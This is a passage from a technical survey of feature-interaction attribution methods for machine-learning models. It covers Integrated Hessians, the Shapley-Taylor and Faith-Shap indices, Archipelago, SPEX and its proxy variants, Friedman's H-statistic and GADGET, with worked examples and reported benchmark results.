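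Second, the pair scores can change a lot even when the outputs do not. For example, OR can be written as max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs exactly along the bend. After smoothing, the second derivative is −b/4 everywhere on the line and the pair score is −b/8. The score is −1.25 for b = 10 and −12.5 for b = 100, while the actual interaction stays close to −1. This problem does not arise when the line only crosses a bend. A user can check for it by repeating the calculation with a different b.

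A smaller b makes the calculation easier. For a network with one softplus unit and d features, the number of grid points needed for an error of ε is at most a constant times db²/ε (Theorem 1), so halving b cuts this bound to a quarter. Janizek and colleagues saw the same trend in randomly initialised networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers. Many language models already use smooth activation functions, such as GELU, which don't need to be replaced.

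### Tests on known interactions

In the original tests of the method in 2020, Janizek and colleagues began by measuring how long it took to score every pair of features in 1,000 examples, using a five-layer network with 5, 50 or 500 features. Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods with few features but faster than most of them with many. The alternatives needed at least d² separate runs of the network for d features, while a graphics processor can compute much of the Hessian in parallel. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value to sets of features, would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours with 500 features.

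Next they tested whether the method finds the strongest interactions. They generated data with ten random features and made the target a weighted sum of 20 of the 45 possible pairwise interactions. A ReLU network learned this almost perfectly. Each method then ranked the interactions, and the researchers removed them from the target one at a time, strongest first, by multiplying them by random noise. They retrained the network after each removal. A better ranking should make the error rise faster.

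They repeated the test with five kinds of interaction: products, maxima, minima, the hyperbolic tangent of a sum, and the cosine of a sum. They report in the main text that Integrated Hessians beat every existing method on all five, but in the appendix they describe a tie with the sampled Shapley interaction index, so the advantage over that index was speed rather than accuracy.

Another test used five features with ten interactions. In one dataset all the interactions were products, and in the other they were minima and maxima. The test compared each method's ranking of the interactions with the true ranking using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

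| Method | Products, single examples | Minima and maxima, single examples | Both datasets, averaged over examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 | 1.000 |
| Hessian at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 | 1.000 |

The near-zero scores for the plain Hessian support integrating along a line. Yet Integrated Hessians also did poorly on single examples with minima and maxima. The function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where IG gave x₁ all the credit, shows why. After the baseline, the line never meets the bend where x₁ = x₂, so all of that credit counts as a main effect of x₁ and the pair gets 0. Averaging the sizes of the scores over many examples recovered the correct order in both datasets, but it did so even for the plain Hessian.

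### Negation and drug combinations

Janizek and colleagues also used the method to compare two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction, which is consistent with it having learned negation. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

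When they lengthened "a bad movie" to "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative adjectives interacted positively with each other because each one had less effect than it would have had alone. DistilBERT was already 99.81% confident that the review was negative with one adjective, and 99.84% confident with four. A positive interaction here doesn't mean that the adjectives made the review sound better. The interactions follow the same pattern as OR, with the signs reversed because the effect is negative.

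These sentences illustrate what pair scores can show, but a few chosen examples don't establish how often the scores are useful. Janizek and colleagues report that many other interactions were less intuitive. They suggest that the training data may have been too limited, or that the model may have learned interactions among more than two words.

The other application used 12,362 samples from research on acute myeloid leukaemia. Each sample recorded how a patient's cancer cells responded to a pair of drugs, and a network predicted the response from 1,235 features of the drugs and cells. IG ranked the presence of Venetoclax as the most important feature, but its score varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians traced part of this variation to the second drug. Venetoclax had a strong negative interaction with Artemisinin, meaning that the predicted response to both was weaker than the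 sum of their separate effects.

Data from outside the model confirmed this interaction (p = 0.00023). The interaction also tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer-related genes. Without the outside data, the score would have described only the network. Janizek and colleagues warn that if a network has learned a misleading correlation, its interaction scores will reflect it.

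### Dependence on the baseline

Like IG, Integrated Hessians explains one example relative to one baseline. If a feature has the same value in both, all its interaction scores are zero. When there is no natural baseline, Janizek and colleagues suggest averaging over baselines drawn from the training data, a variant they call Expected Hessians.

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested several interaction methods, including Integrated Hessians, with different baselines. They trained small networks to tell well-formed strings of symbols from slightly corrupted ones, until the networks made no mistakes. In one artificial language, a string was well formed if its first two symbols were identical. A network that always answers correctly must compare those two symbols, so a faithful method should rank their interaction highest.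 They graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where random interaction scores would get about 0.5.

The baselines included zeros, well-formed strings and corrupted strings. Performance varied widely, but some methods recovered the grammatical rules with specific settings. The researchers could tell which settings worked because they knew the correct answer, but users of a real language model usually can't. Jumelet and Zuidema also caution that success on such small tasks may not carry over to natural language.

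### Second derivatives in recent language models

Computing the full Hessian is impractical for a large language model, because each token's embedding contains thousands of numbers. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use a cheaper estimate as one part of a score for each token. To explain why a model predicted a particular next token, HETA combines three quantities for each earlier token i:

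- Mᵢ, the token's share of the information that flows through the model's attention layers to the position of the prediction
- Sᵢ, the size of the second derivatives of the prediction's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding
- KLᵢ, the amount by which the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked

The score is Mᵢ × (½Sᵢ + ½KLᵢ) with the default weights. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

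HETA gives one score per token and none for pairs. Pramanik and colleagues describe Sᵢ as capturing interactions, and their appendix defines it with second derivatives that link the token to all the others. But the estimate in their main text uses only the second derivatives within the token's own embedding. The second derivative of x₁x₂ with respect to either feature alone is zero, so such an estimate would miss the interaction. The masking term would respond to the interaction but wouldn't identify the other feature.

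They compared HETA with nine other methods, including IG, on four models, from Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. One measure of faithfulness, Soft-NC, disturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how far the model's predictions shift. On a test of long-range associations such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 with GPT-J, IG scored 1.87, and no other method scored above 2.05. HETA also led on the other two datasets. Soft-NC may favour HETA somewhat, since HETA already includes the effect of masking each token.

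In another test, they joined a story passage to a science passage that answered a question, then subtracted the story's attribution from the science passage's. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10, the best alternative between 3.35 and 3.78, and IG between −0.41 and −0.28. These numbers are hard to interpret because, according to the paper, each method's attributions add up to 1 before the subtraction, so a method without negative scores could not exceed 1.

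Removing any of the three components made the results worse, which suggests that adding second derivatives improves on attention and masking alone. HETA needs more time and memory than simpler methods. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second derivatives in only the last six layers.

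## Interaction indices and the search for interactions in large inputs

Interaction indices use only a model's outputs, not the derivatives that Integrated Hessians requires, so they also work for decision trees, ReLU networks and commercial models whose internals are secret. The user masks some features by replacing them with baseline values or a blank token, runs the model, and compares the outputs. Let f(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the others are masked.

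With n features there are 2ⁿ such sets, each with its own synergy, so a readable explanation has to stop at some maximum set size, often pairs. The best-known indices differ mainly in how they handle the synergies of larger sets.

### A three-way interaction reported as pairs

Suppose the output is 1 when three switches, A, B and C, are all on, and 0 otherwise. If all three are off in the baseline, this is a pure three-way synergy of 1. The table shows how three indices account for it when the explanation includes nothing larger than pairs. The last two columns give the shares for a synergy of t features, where t is at least 3.

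| Index | Each pair | Each single feature | Sum of all scores | Each pair, t features | Each single feature, t features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | ⅓ | 2½ | 1/(t − 1) | 1/t |
| Shapley-Taylor | ⅓ | 0 | 1 | 2/[t(t − 1)] | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | ½ | −⅙ | 1 | 6/[t(t + 1)] | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] |

The Shapley interaction index averages the pairwise interaction formula over the possible sets of other features already present. In a three-way AND of A, B and C, the interaction between A and B is 1 if C is on and 0 if C is off. The index weights these cases by treating A and B as one unit and adding that unit and C in random order. C comes first half the time, so the pair gets ½. Each single feature gets its Shapley value, ⅓. The index also counts small synergies more than once. In a two-switch AND, the pair gets 1 and each switch gets another ½.

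Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced Shapley-Taylor, which adds A, B and C separately in random order and computes the interaction of A and B with only the features that come before both of them present. C comes before both in a third of the orders, so the pair gets ⅓. Single features get only their main effects, which are 0 here. In general, a synergy among no more features than the maximum size goes entirely to the set of those features, and a larger one is split equally among its subsets of the maximum size.

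Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the scores that best approximate the model. For every set S, the scores of the single features and pairs inside S should add up to roughly f(S). The match must be exact when all features are present and when none are. For the other sets, Faith-Shap minimises the squared error, giving a set of s features a weight proportional to

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

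where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With three switches, all these weights are equal, and by symmetry every switch gets the same score a and every pair the same score b. The solution takes three steps:

1. With all three switches on, the scores must add up to 1, so 3a + 3b = 1 and b = ⅓ − a.
2. With one switch on, the scores add up to a. With two on, they add up to 2a + b, which is a + ⅓. The true output is 0 in both cases.
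3. The total error is therefore proportional to a² + (a + ⅓)², which is smallest at a = −⅙. This gives b = ½.

The Shapley-Taylor scores have twice the squared error in this example. But the better-fitting method gives each switch a negative score, even though no switch ever lowers the output.

The three indices are also closely related to integrated gradients (IG). Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p. The second derivative of the average output with respect to the probabilities of two features is their average interaction. Tsai and colleagues show that all three indices score a pair by integrating this derivative from p = 0 to p = 1, with different weights: 1 for the Shapley interaction index, 2(1 − p) for Shapley-Taylor and 6p(1 − p) for Faith-Shap. Shapley-Taylor thus gives most weight to inputs with few features present, and Faith-Shap to inputs with about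 half of them present. In the three-switch example, the derivative is p, and the weighted integrals are ½, ⅓ and ½.

### Arguments for each index

For two features A and B, the Shapley interaction index is the amount by which A's Shapley value changes when B goes from always absent to always present. This score is the same whether the explanation covers only pairs or also includes triples.

However, its scores do not add up to the change in the output, and Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess depends on the size of the interaction. For a ten-way interaction of 1, the pair scores alone add up to 5. In a majority vote among three switches, every pair scores 0, because two switches have an interaction of +1 when the remaining one is off and −1 when it is on. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider restoring the total by subtracting half of each pair's score from each of its two members. In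 the three-switch example, this gives each switch −⅙, the same as Faith-Shap. (Their paper implies −⅓, but the scores then add up to only ½.)

Shapley-Taylor satisfies completeness, and its scores for sets below the maximum size equal the synergies of those sets. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that its emphasis on the largest sets can be an advantage or a disadvantage, depending on the purpose.

Tsai and colleagues give an example where it is a disadvantage. Eleven people work on a task that requires at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so the whole team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Their scores are:

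| Index | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | +0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 because a person working alone produces nothing. It then has to spread the 5.5 over the 55 pairs, which makes cooperation look beneficial. Faith-Shap comes close to the actual rule, though it wrongly implies that one person alone would produce 0.95. Faith-Shap is the natural choice for a user who wants to predict the output for other combinations of features, while Shapley-Taylor is better for one who wants to know exactly what each feature does alone.

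Faith-Shap also needed fewer model runs to estimate in the experiments of Tsai and colleagues. For film reviews of 15 words, its pair scores reached a set accuracy after 887 runs, compared with 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. For a bank dataset with 17 features, the numbers were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. Part of the difference comes from the estimation methods, since the experiments used regression for Faith-Shap and random orderings for the other two. In one review, "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had a strongly positive one (0.818).

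### Archipelago

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, argue that an interaction score is the wrong number to show people. Negative adjectives such as "bad" and "awful" can interact positively, as in the previous section, yet readers expect the pair to score as negative. Their method, Archipelago, therefore uses interactions only to decide which features belong together, and then scores each group by its total effect:

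1. For every pair of features, compute the pairwise interaction twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with all others at the baseline.
2. Square the two results and average them. This is the strength of the pair's interaction.
3. Keep the strongest pairs, and merge pairs that share a feature. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "bad", the three words form one group.
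4. Score each group by f(group) − f(none), the change in the output when only that group is present. A feature outside every group gets its own score in the same way.

The scores add up to the total change in the output if no interactions remain between the groups.

Tsang and colleagues compared the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores with human judgements. For phrases in film reviews, the correlation with human sentiment ratings was 0.836 for Archipelago, 0.737 for IG summed over the phrase, 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. For photographs, they measured how well the scores separated the segments showing the predicted object from the other segments. Archipelago reached 0.919 and IG 0.786, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

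The comparison with IG is informative because both methods estimate a phrase's total effect. The low correlations for Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians are less informative, because people rated the whole phrase, while these methods measure only the part of its effect that the separate words do not explain.

Archipelago also discards the sign of an interaction by squaring it, so AND and OR both produce one group with a score of 1. It can miss an interaction completely, because step 1 uses only two contexts. In a majority vote among five switches, changing any two makes no difference when the other three are all off or all on, so every pair has a strength of 0. Tsang and colleagues assume that few interactions appear only when some of the other features are present and others are masked. In support, they found that the strongest pairs changed little when they added random contexts.

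### The cost of checking every set

Archipelago requires about n² model runs, or a million for an input of 1,000 words. Indices that cover larger sets cost much more, because the number of sets of d features grows roughly as n to the power d:

| Features | Pairs | Triples | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.3 trillion |

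Exact scores also require the model's output for all 2ⁿ masks, which is about a million for 20 features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard benchmark for interaction indices therefore included no dataset with more than 20 features.

One workaround is to shortlist features first. Dhamdhere and colleagues used IG to pick the most influential words in a sentence and computed interactions only among those. This takes much less computation, but it can drop features whose effects cancel, such as the two XOR switches.

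### SPEX

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) finds large interactions among as many as 1,000 features without checking every set of features. It relies on the assumptions that only a few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each involves only a few features.

The method describes the model's output with a Fourier transform, which writes any function of masks as a sum with one coefficient c(T) for every set of features T:

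f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × c(T), summed over all sets T

The exponent |S ∩ T| is the number of features of T that are present, so each term changes sign whenever one of its features is masked or restored. XOR needs only two terms, a constant of ½ and a coefficient of −½ for the pair. AND needs four, each of size ¼. Coefficients are less intuitive than synergies, but they are less sensitive to noise because each one averages over all the masks, so random errors largely cancel. A synergy adds and subtracts individual outputs, which accumulates their errors. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search based on synergies failed in practice for this reason.

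SPEX works as follows:

1. **Masks.** Draw eight random masks and combine them in all 2⁸ = 256 ways. Run the model on each combination.
2. **Sums.** Apply the Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. This gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
3. **Identification.** To find out which set a large coefficient belongs to, flip some features in all 256 masks (from present to masked, or the reverse) and run the model again. The sum changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the flipped features. Flipping one feature at a time would take n repetitions. SPEX instead chooses the flips with an error-correcting code, a technique for sending messages over noisy channels. This takes about t × log₂ n repetitions for sets of up to t features and tolerates some errors. Kang and colleagues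 set t to 5.
4. **Subtraction.** Do all of this with three different collections of masks. Subtract each identified coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. Repeat until no new ones appear.
5. **Surrogate.** Add up the identified terms. The result is a surrogate function, a simple formula that predicts the model's output for any mask of this one input.

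For 1,000 features, the number of model runs is about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ 1,000, or 38,000. All the masks are fixed in advance, so the user can run the model on them in parallel. The user can then calculate synergies or any of the indices above from the surrogate, without running the model again.

### Tests and case studies of SPEX

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, passages from DROP (whose questions require counting or arithmetic) and Wikipedia articles from HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). The features were words in the reviews and DROP passages, and sentences in the HotpotQA articles. DistilBERT classified the reviews, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters answered the questions. For the questions, f(S) was based on the probability of the model's original answer when its input contained only the features in S.

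The measure of faithfulness was R², the share of the variation in the model's output, across 10,000 random masks, that the surrogate reproduced. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On short inputs, SPEX was about as faithful as the best indices that check every set. On long inputs, where those indices were too slow to run, it was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score single features.

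HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than Faith-Shap and a related index did, with fewer model runs. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. These results are encouraging, but the labels show what a person would need, and a model could reach the same answer in a different way.

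In one case study, GPT-4o mini was wrong 92.1% of the time on a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which is consistent with the model responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. In another case study, a model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. The patches showing the dog and the ball had positive interactions with each other, while different parts of the dog had negative interactions because they were partly redundant.

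### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs to explain one answer is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by using another regularity: when a large set of features has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too.

To measure this, they took the largest coefficients for 20 examples from sentiment and image-captioning tasks. For each coefficient's set of features, they removed one feature at a time and checked whether the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, it did in more than 80% of cases. They had first run SPEX until its surrogate reached an R² of 0.9, so the figure applies to examples that SPEX can explain well.

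Decision trees suit this structure. A tree first splits on the feature with the largest effect and then on features that matter in combination with it, so it finds an interaction by way of its smaller parts. ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Run the model on randomly masked copies of the input.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. These are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
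3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. In two of the tasks, about 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set.
4. If it improves accuracy, re-estimate the kept coefficients by regression on the model's outputs.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with the LASSO, a linear model that gives most features a weight of zero and ignores interactions. They used four datasets:

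| Dataset | Features | Number of features | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 256–512 | DistilBERT |
| DROP | words | 256–512 | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
| MS-COCO captions | image patches and words | 60–85 | CLIP |

ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average, and it kept improving with more model runs after the LASSO had stopped. On film reviews and captions, it matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because training the trees also takes time.

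The features can also be training examples rather than parts of an input. In one case study, they were photographs from CIFAR-10, and f(S) measured how confidently a network trained only on the photographs in S classified a particular test image. ProxySPEX found near-duplicates that made each other redundant. It also found photographs from different classes that were more useful together, which can happen when they jointly define the boundary between the classes.

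In another, the features were attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens. Butler and colleagues switched off different combinations of heads in Llama 3.1 and measured its accuracy on US history questions. They then removed the heads that ProxySPEX rated least important. This left the model more accurate than when they removed heads chosen by the LASSO or used the best of 5,000 random selections. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in later layers than in early ones.

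### ProxySHAP

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) identify two weaknesses in ProxySPEX. The time needed to extract Fourier coefficients grows exponentially with tree depth, which forces users to simplify the trees. The results also describe the trees, and ProxySPEX does not correct for differences between the trees and the model.

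ProxySHAP skips the Fourier transform. An input reaches a given leaf of a tree only if certain features are present and certain others are masked. Each leaf's contribution to an interaction therefore has an exact formula, and ProxySHAP adds up the contributions of all the leaves. Features that never appear on the same path through a tree don't interact in that tree, which immediately rules out most sets of features.

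ProxySHAP can then estimate the interactions in the error, f minus the trees' prediction, and add them to the trees' interactions. This correction makes the result exact if there are enough masks, but adds more noise than it removes if there are too few. For interactions of up to k features, the bound on the correction's variance grows as n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features.

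Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had the lowest error with either few or many model runs. The most accurate methods had previously been ProxySPEX with few runs and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, with many. ProxySHAP also works with thousands of features.

### When sparsity fails

All these searches depend on the model having a suitable structure. The evidence for sparsity is fairly good. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and also found that only a small fraction were large and the vast majority were close to zero. But Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

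If the output is 1 only when ten particular words are all present, there is a single synergy, but the Fourier transform has 1,024 coefficients, each of size 1/1,024. SPEX looks for a few large coefficients on sets of about five features or fewer, so it would find little. ProxySPEX also needs interactions with large coefficients to contain smaller interactions that have large coefficients too. XOR breaks this pattern because the pair of switches has a large coefficient but neither switch has one on its own. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do worse on sparse functions without this nested structure.

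Users can detect many of these failures by testing the surrogate on new masks, where a low R² means that the listed interactions do not describe the model well. Completeness does not provide a comparable test for IG.

### Masked text and real text

A high R² can also be misleading, because random masks hide each word with a probability of ½. For a 300-word review, they almost always hide between 120 and 180 words. A surrogate can accurately predict the model's output on such fragments and still be wrong about the complete review, or about the review with two words missing.

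Tests that remove only the most important features stay closer to the original text. In such a test by Butler and colleagues, removing the features that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected by single-feature methods. This suggests that the interactions also matter when the text is nearly complete.

Masking can also change the meaning of a sentence. In an example from Kang and colleagues, "Her acting never fails to impress", removing "never" turns the sentence into a complaint, so the change in the output measures the difference between two opposite claims. Masking treats the removed word as simply absent, and IG makes the same assumption about its baseline. Interaction scores at least show that "never" and "fails" affect the output jointly, while single-feature methods credit both words for the positive prediction.

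### Reading a long list of sets

A user who gets 200 coefficients for one answer still has to interpret them. Both research teams acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single-feature scores and call for better ways to display them. Converting the coefficients into one of the indices helps, but the user has to choose an index, and the three-switch example shows how much that choice can change the numbers. Archipelago's merged groups are easier to read because no feature appears twice, but they hide how the features within a group combine.

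People can also find a plausible story in almost any list of words. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose stricter standards for interpretation methods. They list SPEX, which Yu helped develop, among the methods that struggle to meet some of them. They want methods tested on at least dozens of datasets, but the SPEX paper used three and the ProxySPEX paper used four.

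They also recommend blind review with decoys, and describe a study of an inherited heart disease that used it. Biologists judged gene interactions without knowing which ones a method based on random forests had ranked at the top, which it had ranked in the middle and which were random. The same test would work for language models. If readers found random sets of words as convincing as the top-ranked ones, their approval would not be evidence that the method works.

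## Interactions over a dataset and explanations for regions of it

The interaction scores in the previous section describe one example at a time. Averaging over a dataset can make a feature that interacts with another appear to have no effect. For example, if f = x₁x₂ and each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability, the slope with respect to x₁ is +1 when x₂ is +1 and −1 when x₂ is −1. The average slope is 0, although changing x₁ changes the output in every example.

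With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients (IG) gives each feature a score of x₁x₂/2. The score is ½ when the features have the same sign and −½ otherwise, so its signed mean is 0 and its mean absolute value is ½. The mean absolute value shows that x₁ matters. However, the function (x₁ + x₂)/2, which has no interaction, gives the same signed mean, mean absolute value, root mean square and maximum, so none of these summaries can show that the effect of x₁ reverses when x₂ changes.

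### Average curves and individual curves

A partial dependence curve shows how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To find its height at a value v, the user sets the feature to v in every example, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model and averages the predictions:

PDⱼ(v) = mean over examples of f(v, the example's other features)

For x₁x₂, this is v times the average of x₂, which is 0, so the curve is flat. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, proposed ranking features by how much their partial dependence curves vary. This rule would give both features an importance of 0.

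Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves skip the averaging and show one line per example. For x₁x₂, half of the lines rise and half fall. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, trained a random forest on data where the slope for x₂ was −6 or +6, depending on the sign of x₃. The partial dependence curve for x₂ was almost flat, while the individual curves ran in opposite directions. Individual curves show that x₂ interacts with another feature, but not which one. A partial dependence surface for x₂ and x₃ showed the reversal, but the user has to know which pair to plot.

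Another option is to report how much the slopes vary around their average, as *RHALE* does (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, the slope for x₂ is −5 or +5, so the average is 0, but the standard deviation of 5 reveals the hidden effect. The feature that decides the sign, x₃, gets 0 for both, because the output jumps when x₃ crosses zero and does not change with x₃ anywhere else. Gkolemis and colleagues accept this result because they count the whole term as an effect of x₂, but a reader could wrongly conclude that x₃ is irrelevant.

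### Friedman's H-statistic

The H-statistic measures the strength of an interaction over a dataset. If two features do not interact, their joint partial dependence surface is the sum of their separate curves, once all of these are shifted to have a mean of zero. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, measure the share of the surface's variance that the separate curves miss:

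H²ⱼₖ = Σ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σ PDⱼₖ²

The sums run over the examples. For x₁x₂, the surface is x₁x₂ and both curves are 0, so H² is 1 and the joint effect is entirely interaction. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the three terms have equal variance, so H² is ⅓. Other versions of the statistic test for interactions between one feature and all the others together, or among three features.

A trained model rarely has an H of exactly zero, even if the true relationship has no interactions. Friedman and Popescu therefore estimate how large H would be by chance. They fit a model without interactions, shuffle its errors among the examples, add them back to its predictions, and train the full model on the result. Any interaction in the new model is due to chance. They tested this on 5,000 artificial examples with 100 features, of which only eight mattered. Using H, they correctly identified a three-way interaction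 among x₁, x₂ and x₃ and a pairwise one between x₄ and x₅, and found no sign of others among the features they examined. They caution that real data seldom show such sharp distinctions.

The H-statistic has several known weaknesses:

- It measures interaction relative to the pair's own joint effect. In 100x₃ + 0.01x₁x₂, the pair x₁ and x₂ has an H² of 1, although it hardly affects the output. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of all the predictions instead, which gives about 10⁻⁸ if x₃ is also −1 or +1.
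- For irrelevant features, the numerator and denominator are both close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise. In a simulation by Greenwell and colleagues, the statistic missed the true interaction and ranked pairs of irrelevant features first.
- Correlated features can produce false interactions. A model can represent the curved effect of one feature as an interaction between that feature and a near-copy of it. Partial dependence also runs the model on unrealistic combinations of values.
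- It is slow to compute. Using only part of the data saves time but makes the result unstable, according to *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey of methods for the insurance industry.

H² also has no sign, so it is 1 for both x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂.

### Neural Interaction Detection

Neural Interaction Detection avoids running the model at all. Michael Tsang, Dehua Cheng and Yan Liu introduced it in 2017, before Tsang and Liu worked on Archipelago. It finds interactions in the weights of a feed-forward network, in which every feature has its own weight into each unit of the first hidden layer. Two features can interact only if they both reach some common unit. The score of a pair is

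Σ over first-layer units of z × min(|w₁|, |w₂|)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights from the two features to the unit. The factor z measures the unit's possible influence on the output. To find it, the method multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, and adds up the paths. The minimum keeps the score low if either feature barely reaches the unit. Tsang, Cheng and Liu also train the network with a penalty on large weights, so that unnecessary connections shrink towards zero.

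When x₁ and x₂ are each −1 or +1, x₁x₂ equals ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1. This network has two hidden units, each with weights of size 1, so the pair's score is 2. But the score can be positive even when there is no interaction. On the same inputs, the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 10) equals x₁ + x₂ + 10, which has no interaction, but the pair's score is 1. The weights show where an interaction could arise, but they don't show whether one occurs on the data.

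The formula also does not apply directly to other architectures. A convolutional network uses the same weights at many positions in an image, and a transformer's attention layers change the strength of the connections between tokens with each input. A list of strong pairs from such a method, or from the H-statistic, does not show how one feature's effect changes with the other.

### Splitting the data where effects change

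GADGET (generalized additive decomposition of global effects) answers this by dividing the data into regions where each feature has nearly the same effect on every example. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, build the regions with a decision tree:

1. Draw the individual curves for each feature of interest, and shift each curve to have a mean of zero. This removes everything that does not depend on that feature.
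2. At each of a series of feature values, square the distance between each curve and the average curve. The sum of these squares is the feature's heterogeneity.
3. Try every possible split of the data, such as "age at most 32" against "age above 32". Recompute the heterogeneity in both parts and add it up over all features of interest.
4. Keep the split with the lowest total, and repeat within each part until further splits bring little improvement.

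In the sign-flip example, every individual curve for x₁ is a line with a slope of +1 or −1. Splitting by the sign of x₂ puts the rising lines in one region and the falling lines in the other, so the heterogeneity within each region drops to zero. Averaging IG scores within these regions would still hide the reversal in x₁'s effect, because x₁ takes both signs in each region and its mean score is 0. Plotting the IG scores against x₁ shows the reversal as slopes of +½ and −½. These are half as steep as the individual curves because IG assigns the other half of the interaction to x₂.

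Herbinger and colleagues prove that GADGET removes all the heterogeneity if the user lets it split on every interacting feature and it makes enough splits. They also show that the method works with Shapley values and accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects are curves built from small changes within the range of the data, which avoids most unrealistic combinations of feature values.

They tested the method on a noisy version of the sign-flip, where the output is x₃ + 3x₁ when x₃ is positive and x₃ − 3x₁ otherwise. A neural network learned the function from 500 examples, and its partial dependence curve for x₁ was nearly horizontal. GADGET split the data once, at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 99% of the heterogeneity.

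Strong correlation made the splits less reliable. With a correlation of 0.7 or less between x₁ and x₃, all versions of GADGET split on x₃ first in each of 30 repetitions. At 0.9, for neural networks, the version based on partial dependence did so in 70% of repetitions, compared with 97% for Shapley values and 100% for accumulated local effects.

A model can also learn accidental interactions, so Herbinger and colleagues first test which features interact. They shuffle the true answers, retrain the model and measure each feature's heterogeneity, and typically repeat this 100 or 200 times. A feature passes if its heterogeneity in the model trained on the unshuffled data exceeds 95% of its values from the shuffled runs. In one simulation, x₁ and x₂ interacted, x₃ was a noisy copy of x₂, and x₄ was irrelevant. The test almost always selected only x₁ and x₂. Without the test, GADGET also split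 on x₃ and sometimes on x₄.

They then applied the method to three real datasets:

| Dataset | Model | Regions | Heterogeneity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | random forest | 2 | 88% |
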